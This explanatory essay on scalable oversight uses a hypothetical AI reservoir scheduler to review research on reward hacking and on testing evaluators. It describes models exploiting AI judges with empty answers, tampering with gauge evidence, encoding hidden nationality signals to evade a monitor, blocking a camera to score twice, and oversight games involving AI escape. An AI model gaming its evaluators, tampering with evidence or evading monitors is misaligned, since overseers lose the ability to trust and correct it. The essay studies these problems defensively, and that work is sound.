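Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, using 14 kinds of empty answer that AI judges sometimes accept, such as a single opening bracket. The model they trained almost never gave such answers on its own, so they first taught it to give them occasionally. It then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of their 36 main runs. The first trick it adopted was always the one with the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs. The more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one.

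The model exploited its judge only on hard problems. The training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If seven honest attempts fail and an empty answer passes, the empty answer is strongly reinforced. On an easy problem, where most attempts pass, it would be reinforced much less. Finding a schedule that protects the fish, the farms and the revenue together is probably also hard, with most honest attempts failing. Before training, the company could estimate the risk of such exploitation by sampling the scheduler's proposals and checking those the evaluator approved. Lyu and colleagues had an answer key for every problem, but the company would need someone who could recognise a wrong approval.

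### Gaming the evaluator and tampering with its evidence

Everything described so far is reward gaming, Leike and colleagues' term for when an agent finds behaviour that the scoring process rates too highly, without interfering with that process. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process itself. It might alter the human feedback, the reward model's inputs or code, or the score stored in memory. Super Mario World, for example, lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score.

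Suppose the evaluator checks only the river's average level each day. A scheduler that makes the level rise and fall sharply within each day while keeping the average steady is gaming the evaluator, and the remedy is an evaluator that checks hourly levels. If the scheduler edits the gauge's records, a better evaluator won't help because it would be reasoning correctly from false data, so the company would have to protect the records instead.

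A scheduler could also tamper with the evidence without interfering with any computer. A month of sharp releases might pile up gravel at the lower end of the pool that holds the company's only gauge, keeping the pool high even when the rest of the river was nearly dry. The releases might all be within the licence and the readings would still be accurate, but the gauge would no longer show conditions at the spawning beds. The company couldn't prevent this with passwords, because the scheduler's job is to move water.

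### Showing the judge a simulated outcome

One response is to delay the verdict until the judge has seen some consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. They used this method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, to train the second of the two shopping chatbots described earlier. The customer decides what to buy, a world model generates a likely outcome, and the customer rates the chatbot after seeing that outcome.

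Liang and colleagues describe the difference in terms of two values. In simplified form:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s, z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}[U(s, z)]$$

Here $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ is the state of the world (such as whether a television has 8K resolution), and $U$ is how well things turn out for the customer. In both formulas, $z$ affects what the customer buys. The first formula describes the television using the customer's beliefs $b$, which the chatbot helped to form, while the second uses $P$, the world model's prediction given its own information $w$.

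Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Buying a set that has it is worth 1 to the customer, buying one that lacks it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot falsely says that a set has 8K, and the customer becomes 90% sure that it does and buys it. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an honest chatbot's customer would buy nothing, honesty would get 0, so training on foresight favours the lie. If the world model assigns only a 10% chance that the set has 8K, the hindsight value of the lie is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so training on hindsight favours honesty.

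This works only if the chatbot's words can't influence the simulated outcome. If the language model simulating the purchase has the conversation in its prompt, it might treat the claim about 8K as true. Liang and colleagues point out that leaving the conversation out prevents this.

The tests covered three settings, in which a chatbot advised a simulated customer on shopping, restaurants or online courses by describing three options, each with a price and eight features. In the shopping tests, one chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value of its customers' choices fell to −0.71. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction was 0.41, but the true value rose to 0.18. In the restaurant and course tests, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true value, while simulated outcomes raised true value.

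In the study with 200 real people, which used a newer model, people who used the hindsight chatbot made choices with an average value of 0.43, compared with −0.16 for the other group. Their first ratings were almost as high as the other group's and barely changed when they learned the outcome (3.69 before and 3.71 after). Their first ratings were also correlated with how well they had chosen, which was not true of the other group.

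### When a wrong simulator still helps

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even when the chatbot's own model does the simulating, since the chatbot gains nothing by distorting a prediction that its words don't affect. When they tested this in the shopping setting, the chatbot's model simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model, but the true value was still 0.12, not far below 0.18 and much better than −0.71.

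The television example shows why accuracy can matter so little. If a poor world model gave the set a 40% chance of having 8K, the lie would score 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and training would still favour honesty. Training would favour the lie only if the model put the chance above 50%. For the same reason, a simulator that always predicted 20% too few fish would still rank most schedules correctly. Random errors that vary between simulations tend to cancel out over a long training run.

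The dangerous errors are persistent ones that favour particular choices. A chatbot can't change a television, but it can learn to recommend products whose faults the simulator doesn't know about. The reservoir scheduler has much more freedom to exploit such errors, because the simulated season has to depend on the schedule. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good schedules, and the simulator misjudges each one's value by a fixed random amount, typically about $100,000. The schedule that looks best will seem, on average, about $320,000 better than it is. With only ten schedules, the figure would be about $150,000. A stronger scheduler that searches more widely therefore needs a more accurate simulator.

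Keeping the scheduler's words out of the simulation removes its reward for optimistic talk, but it can still be rewarded for exploiting the simulator's errors, such as a river that doesn't exist. Liang and colleagues' experiments hardly tested this second problem, because their simulator only had to determine whether a product met a customer's requirement. They acknowledge that a simple query may not capture causes and effects that unfold in many stages over a long period.

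The simulation must also run for long enough, because the fishery could look healthy throughout a simulated season and still collapse in year six. Liang and colleagues proved that a judge's verdicts approach the ideal ones as the simulated period grows, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. That factor can be close to one, so the bound may shrink slowly. If each year counts 5% less than the year before, the share of total value that lies beyond the first $n$ years is $0.95^n$. A one-year simulation would then cover only 5% of the total value, and covering 90% would take 45 years.

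### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take almost the opposite approach in *MONA*. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is meant to stop an agent from learning plans that people don't understand. The Google DeepMind researchers were concerned with multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more actions together earn an undeserved reward that none of them would earn alone. Piling up gravel below the gauge and later cutting the flow would be an example.

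In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s_t$ chooses the action $a$ that maximises its immediate reward plus all the later rewards it can expect:

$$r(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j > t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA removes the sum and puts a judgement in its place:

$$r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may look years ahead, but must give the score without seeing what the action leads to. Next month's rewards don't count towards tonight's action, so the scheduler is not rewarded for a sharp release tonight that would spoil the gauge next month unless the overseer approves of it.

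Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for correct tests and for a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

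In the second task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances as a cause for concern, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality detected nothing. The MONA model made decisions about as good as the permitted information allowed, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

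The third task was a gridworld in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives results from the original researchers' published data: an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

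Ordinary training and MONA used the same feedback in these comparisons, so the difference came from cutting the link between early actions and later rewards. That is good evidence for the mechanism. But the language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three tasks so that cheating would be rewarded.

MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step. An agent can still gain by making tonight's release sound better than it is, as the first shopping chatbot did. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to choose the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. If the scheduler submits a whole year's plan at once, the gravel trick becomes a single step and MONA does not protect against it.

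### The cost, and who supplies the foresight

An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer wouldn't have recognised. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that top players thought was a blunder until it helped to win the game. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues thought it unnecessary to accept this drawback for the systems of early 2025, because people could usually detect and correct those systems' cheating. They proposed the method for much more capable systems.

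How much performance is lost depends on how accurate the overseer is. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's scores in the gridworld, the agent did the task less reliably. They could restore its performance by letting it plan several steps ahead for itself, but allowing too many steps brought back the camera trick. Even with large errors, some number of steps in between gave good results without cheating, though the researchers could find it only because they knew what cheating looked like.

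Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The new overseer scored each action by the predicted chance of proper behaviour minus the predicted chance of cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that usually fails at a task has few chances to cheat at it. Heath's pilot therefore doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe, or that using one must reduce task performance this much.

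In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's foresight by letting it see how things turn out. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval score. The hidden signals came back because the summary could influence the frozen copy just as it had influenced the original. The researchers therefore warn against basing approval on outcomes, including simulated ones, and name Liang and colleagues' method as one that carries this risk.

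A more knowledgeable forecaster can cause trouble even without seeing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer that relies on a prediction market to predict how well a loan summary will work. Traders who notice the hidden signal will correctly predict a high score, and the overseer will reward the trick without knowing that it exists. Similarly, if the reservoir company asks an AI evaluator, "Will this release lead to good gauge readings?", an accurate yes could lead the company to reward a trick it doesn't know about. The overseer has to understand why an action is supposed to help, so the evaluator's explanation matters as much as its forecast.

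Paul Christiano, who helped devise debate, has suggested building the planner and its supervisor from a single model. One part proposes plans and gets a reward when people judge that the consequences would be good. The other answers those people's questions, such as what a release would do to the gravel, and gets a reward when they judge its answers accurate. Both parts learn from the same data. Christiano usually imagines people setting the planner's reward before they see an action's results, as in MONA.

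One objection is that the planner might learn to plan years ahead while the supervisor could still evaluate plans only a day ahead. Christiano replied that whatever gave the planner this skill should also improve the supervisor, unless someone can name a mechanism that helps only one of them. This is a reasonable answer about ability, but it doesn't ensure that the supervisor reports what the planner knows rather than what the biologist would believe.

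### The two methods at the reservoir

With hindsight simulation, the company would run each proposed schedule through a simulated season and show a biologist the result. With MONA, the biologist would approve or reject each release on its expected merits, and the scheduler's reward would never depend on how the season went. With either method, a reward model or an AI evaluator would in practice imitate the biologist's verdicts, and the scheduler could learn to game it.

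The methods differ most clearly when a schedule is surprising. Suppose a short, strong release in autumn would wash silt out of the gravel and double the number of eggs that survive. A biologist who hasn't thought of this would consider the release a waste of water, and MONA would train the scheduler not to do it. A simulator that included silt would show the extra fish. But the same simulator might contain an error that made some useless release appear to double the fish, and the scheduler would find that release just as readily. The biologist would probably reject that release too, because it would also look like a waste of water.

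In the case of the gravel below the gauge, whether hindsight simulation helps depends on what the company simulates. The trick works as well as it would in reality if the biologist sees only the simulated gauge, but a biologist who sees the simulated spawning beds will notice the damage, provided the simulator models how gravel moves. Instead of a model of gravel movement, MONA needs a biologist who won't approve a series of sharp releases without a good reason, which seems a more modest requirement.

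For slow effects, both methods rely on knowledge that may not exist. A simulator must represent how the fishery declines over five years, and a biologist must foresee it. A biologist can at least reject a schedule because its effects are uncertain, whereas a simulator will simulate a season even if its equations are wrong. The company could reduce this risk by running many simulations with different assumptions and rewarding only the schedules that do well in nearly all of them.

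It could also use simulation to teach the biologist instead of to score the scheduler. Before training, the biologist would study simulated seasons for schedules that other people had written, and compare them with records from real rivers. One of those schedules might include the autumn release, which the biologist could test on one stretch of the river before approving anything like it. During training, nobody would simulate the scheduler's own proposals, so the scheduler could not search the simulator for errors. It could still benefit from any mistaken belief the biologist had picked up from the simulator, but there would be fewer of those to find, and other biologists could dispute them.

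## Testing the evaluator: weaker overseers and shared errors

The scheduler will learn from the evaluator's mistakes as well as its good verdicts, however the company trains it, so the company needs to know how often the evaluator is wrong. It could compare the evaluator's verdicts with those of experts, check whether the evaluator catches known flaws hidden in some schedules, or wait to see which forecasts come true. It could also measure an early sign that usually predicts the long-term effect. These tests would expose many bad evaluators, but an evaluator could pass all of them and still miss slow damage to the river.

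### Comparing non-experts with experts

In 2021 Cotra, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, proposed a test called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers with the model's help, without consulting the experts or their writing. Afterwards, the experts check the answers. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with an AI more capable than any person, except that the experts can tell them where they went wrong.

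Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version in which people could chat with a language model while answering questions. On specialised exam questions, people scored 57% alone, the model scored at most 66%, and people using the model scored 75%. On questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. By published estimates, experts score 90% on the exam questions and 94% on the story questions.

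That was a good result for such a simple method, but on the exam questions it left people overconfident. When the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who did far better alone than the others, so the results for each task come from only four people. They told participants the right answer after every question and used existing answer keys in place of experts.

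Later work has sometimes replaced the non-experts with models too. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied how to help people who want a website but can't specify it in professional detail. Their system asks a series of small multiple-choice questions and builds a full list of requirements from the answers. With one model, this method captured 55% of the intended requirements, compared with 36% for ordinary conversation. In the main tests, though, one language model played the user and another judged the result. Zhou and colleagues checked both against people, but an error the models shared could still raise the score.

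The company could sandwich the reservoir evaluator by having a manager use it to judge 50 old proposals, then asking biologists, engineers and farmers to check the verdicts. This would show whether the manager reaches the same conclusions as people who know the river. But those people may be wrong about the fishery in year five, since experts' numerical predictions in environmental impact statements have been only modestly accurate. The test also needs experts who understand a schedule's consequences better than the scheduler does, and eventually there may be none.

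### Planting known flaws

The company can measure recall directly if it knows where the harms are. An engineer could take 50 sound schedules, add a flaw to each, such as a drop in the river fast enough to strand young fish, and mix them with 50 unaltered schedules to see how often the evaluator raises false alarms. If it catches all 50 flaws, the company can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 6% of flaws like these, because an evaluator that missed 6% would rarely catch them all:

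$$0.94^{50} \approx 0.045$$

This figure covers only the kinds of flaw that the engineer thought of. If the engineer doesn't know that fast drops in water level can strand fish, the test will not include such drops, and the evaluator's score will be the same whether or not it can recognise the danger. The company could include more kinds of flaw by basing some on harms that surprised experts at older dams, or by asking another AI to design them.

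In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had one AI hide a fault in a working computer program and another judge whether the program looked suspicious. The program still had to pass its usual tests but give a wrong result on an input the first AI had chosen. More capable AIs succeeded more often, but only because more of their faults worked. The checking AI was no more likely to miss a working fault when a more capable AI had written it. Engels and colleagues noted that these faults were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, so the result may not hold for subtler ones.

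### Waiting for the outcome

The most direct test is to record the evaluator's forecasts and compare them with what happens. This works well for questions that resolve within months, on which AI now forecasts about as well as experts, but rare harms provide too few results to compare. Suppose the evaluator puts the yearly chance of a damaging flood at 1% when it is really 3%. The chance of a decade without a flood is $0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$, compared with 0.90 if the evaluator were right, so the company would learn very little from a decade without one.

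Pooling three years of records from 100 similar dams would help, because the company could expect about three floods if the evaluator was right and nine if it wasn't. The comparison is less reliable if one storm can flood several of the dams at once.

Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to score. If the company cancels every release that the evaluator flags as dangerous, nobody finds out whether those releases would have done any harm. The record then covers only approved releases, so an evaluator that constantly raises false alarms could look perfect. Where the possible harm is small and reversible, the company could let through a random one in ten of the flagged releases and measure the results, but it could not do this with a release that might flood a town.

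### Early signs of late effects

When an outcome is years away, researchers often substitute an earlier one, called a proxy or surrogate outcome. The share of eggs that survive the first spring could stand in for the number of adult fish five years later. The company would get an answer within months and could check the evaluator against it.

Past records might show that a 10-point drop in egg survival usually leads to an 8% drop in adult fish. If the new schedule lowers egg survival by 5 points, the company would expect 4% fewer adults. But the schedule might also kill the insects that adult fish eat and reduce the number of adult fish by a further 12%, which the egg count would not show. A proxy is reliable only when the action affects the final outcome through the proxy, or at least changes both in the same proportion as before.

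In the late 1980s, for example, a large trial tested drugs meant to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who didn't.

The company could reduce the risk by measuring several early signs, such as eggs, insects and young fish, and by using long records from older dams to check how well each sign predicted the later outcome. It should also keep at least some of these signs out of the scheduler's training, because a scheduler rewarded for egg survival might learn to raise it in ways that harm the adult fish.

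### When the gap in capability grows

An evaluator that passes these tests today may fail when the company buys a better scheduler. Engels and colleagues studied this problem by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop another AI. The games were the test with hidden faults in programs, a debate judged by the overseer, a party game about identifying a secret killer, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape its company's control.

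They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one time in 11. Each model received two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat among models too weak to play it, then rise steadily with general ability, and level off once extra ability no longer helped.

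The results varied by game. In the debate and the escape game, more capable models were better overseers but hardly any better as opponents. With hidden faults, the side hiding the fault gained more from extra ability. The researchers then used the fitted lines to estimate the overseer's chance of success against an AI with a general rating 400 points higher:

| Game | Overseer's success |
|---|---|
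| Debate | 51.7% |
| Secret killer | 13.5% |
| Hidden faults | 10.0% |
| Escape | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would get half the debates right, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. Success rates were generally lower for larger gaps.

These figures already account for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly more capable one, which then oversees the next. Each step is easier than a single large one, but the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so extra steps also add ways to fail. The next table applies the formula to a final AI 400 points more capable than the first overseer, assuming that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability in both roles.

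| Overseer's rating advantage over an equally capable opponent | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% |

A chain of overseers makes things worse if they have no advantage over equally capable opponents. If they do have one, a chain helps more when the capability gap is wide. With an 800-point gap and an 800-point advantage, using five steps instead of one raises the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 88%. Finding a form of oversight that favours the overseer is therefore more important than adding steps. The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that an AI can be trusted as an overseer once the previous one has overseen it successfully, but errors can pass from one level to the next.

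The 10% figures don't estimate how often the company would catch a harmful schedule, because the researchers instructed one side in these games to deceive or escape, whereas the scheduler could damage the river by accident without hiding anything. The approach would still be useful at the reservoir, where the company could plant flaws in the work of several schedulers, from weak to strong, and measure how quickly the evaluator's recall falls as the schedulers get stronger.

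### Two evaluators that miss the same harms

If one evaluator is unreliable, the company might add a second. How much this helps depends on how often they miss the same harms. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models accept the same false claim, which also applies to two evaluators that both call a harmful schedule safe:

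$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of harms that each evaluator misses, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. If each misses 20% and the misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss

$$0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.12$$

or 12%. In that case, whenever one evaluator misses a harm, the other has a 60% chance of missing it too.

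Correlations not far below this are common among language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

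$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product descriptions, 21 combinations of model and prompt provided only as much information as about 2.6 independent votes. If the correlation between evaluators' errors were 0.5, no number of evaluators could provide more information than two independent ones.

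*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, among 130 models, that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when it compared only models from different developers and allowed for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

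This trend is worrying for anyone who hopes that better models will make better evaluators, because the scheduler may share their remaining mistakes. The studies used short questions with known answers, so the correlation could be higher or lower for missed harms to a river.

### Do models favour their own kind?

Similar models may also rate each other too generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to difficult questions, without giving them the right answers. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own.

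In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges favour models from their own family. No model judged its own text, but judges from all four families still supported models from their own family more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. The order of the answers mattered more, as judges changed their choice of winner in 55% of cases when Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers.

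Earlier claims that models prefer their own answers may have been too strong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that a model often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one on questions it gets wrong itself. They therefore compared how often a judge model chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. With this comparison, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

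If the evaluator favours the scheduler's style of writing, the company could give it only the planned gate settings, or have another program rewrite the scheduler's explanation in a standard form. But if both systems are wrong about how fast gravel drains, changing the wording won't help, and the evaluator will approve the bad schedule whoever wrote it.

### Making the errors less alike

Using judges from different model families is the easiest remedy for shared errors, but it seems to help only a little. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and keeping only the best judge from each family left slightly fewer effective votes than the full panel had.

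Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models using simple classifiers that label claims true or false based on each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models' classifiers labeled true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, pairing models from different families raised this share slightly.

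Under the formula, such a change has little effect. For two evaluators that each miss 20% of harms, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from about 10% to 8%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each evaluator misses only 15%, that share falls to about 7%. So the company shouldn't choose a worse second evaluator just because it comes from a different developer.

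Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The company could ask two evaluators whether a release will keep the gravel wet all night, and separately whether it will leave the gravel dry for part of the night. Exactly one of the correct answers is yes, so if both evaluators answer yes to both questions, they share an error. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, this check found 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the data. It cannot find a consistent mistake, such as both evaluators answering each time that the gravel will stay wet when it won't.

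Giving evaluators different evidence may reduce shared errors more than using different models. If two evaluators rely on the same river survey, an error in the survey can mislead both, whoever built them. One could use the survey while the other uses gauge readings and farmers' records. A hydraulic model would add another kind of check, since it doesn't depend on the text language models were trained on. But using a different kind of AI doesn't always prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with AI systems built specifically to make decisions and found that the two tended to make the same errors.

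People's errors overlap less with a model's than another model's errors do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on eight sets of tasks, including spotting dishonest answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models. On 12.7% of all items, groups of three people were right and the leading comparison model was wrong. Always choosing whichever of the two was right would have raised accuracy from the model's 65% to 78%.

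Showing people the AI's suggestions seems to waste much of this advantage. On the questions the model got wrong, people were right 37% of the time when working alone and 21% when they saw three suggested answers. A method that split the task into parts and filled in most of them had a similar effect. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 90% to 81% with the suggestions and to 85% with the other method. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't prove the assistance caused the decline. Their raters were online workers, and a river biologist might be harder to sway.

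Help designed for checking may work better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, an assistant that provided citations raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and made most parts of the review faster. Specialists at the reservoir could also write down their own judgement before seeing anything from the evaluator.

No single specialist understands the whole river, but each may know that a particular answer is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from labels that only identify a wrong answer. Suppose an evaluator has to name the main harm from each schedule out of five possibilities, and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones, chosen at random. If the specialist rules out the evaluator's answer in 5% of cases, the evaluator's error rate is about four times that, or 20%.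 The choice has to be random because a fish biologist who could only rule out harms to fish would never catch the evaluator wrongly naming harm to farms.

### A trial with real consequences

Vivalt scored AI forecasts against the measured effects of real policies, but people rather than an AI had chosen those policies. Zhao and colleagues scored forecasts of AI agents' behaviour, but only a few steps ahead in digital and simulated household tasks. Neither study shows whether an AI can foresee how a more capable AI's decisions will affect a community or an ecosystem. Companies' experience may not answer this question soon, because *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

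A trial could test this directly. Suppose the operators of 40 reservoirs agree to consider an AI scheduler's proposals, within fixed limits on flood storage and minimum flow. The people downstream also agree, in return for compensation if they lose income. The trial could then proceed as follows:

1. A less capable evaluator lists everyone and everything that each proposal might affect, and forecasts the effects of both the old and the new schedule. An independent body seals the forecasts.
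2. Biologists and engineers make their own forecasts, some alone and some with the evaluator's report. The scheduler forecasts the effects of its own proposals too, and a simple rule predicts no change.
3. A lottery picks 20 reservoirs to adopt the new schedules, while the other 20 keep their old ones.
4. Teams that have not seen the forecasts measure egg survival, farm losses and bank erosion. They also ask people along each river what has changed, in case there are effects that nobody forecast.
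5. The researchers compare the forecasts with the difference between the two groups, and count the harms that the evaluator left out.

Even this trial would detect only fairly large effects. If egg survival varies between reservoirs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

$$15 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20}} \approx 4.7$$

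points, so the trial would usually miss a true effect of 5 points. For effects that appear and disappear quickly, such as dry gravel, each reservoir could alternate between the two schedules from week to week and serve as its own comparison.

The researchers would know the effect on eggs within a year, but they might wait five years or more for the effect on adult fish, and by then both AIs would be out of date. They could save the evaluator's inputs and leave the outcomes unpublished, so that newer evaluators could attempt the same forecasts without having seen the answers in their training data. Running evaluators of different strengths on the same proposals would also show how quickly forecasts get worse as the gap in capability between the scheduler and the evaluator grows.
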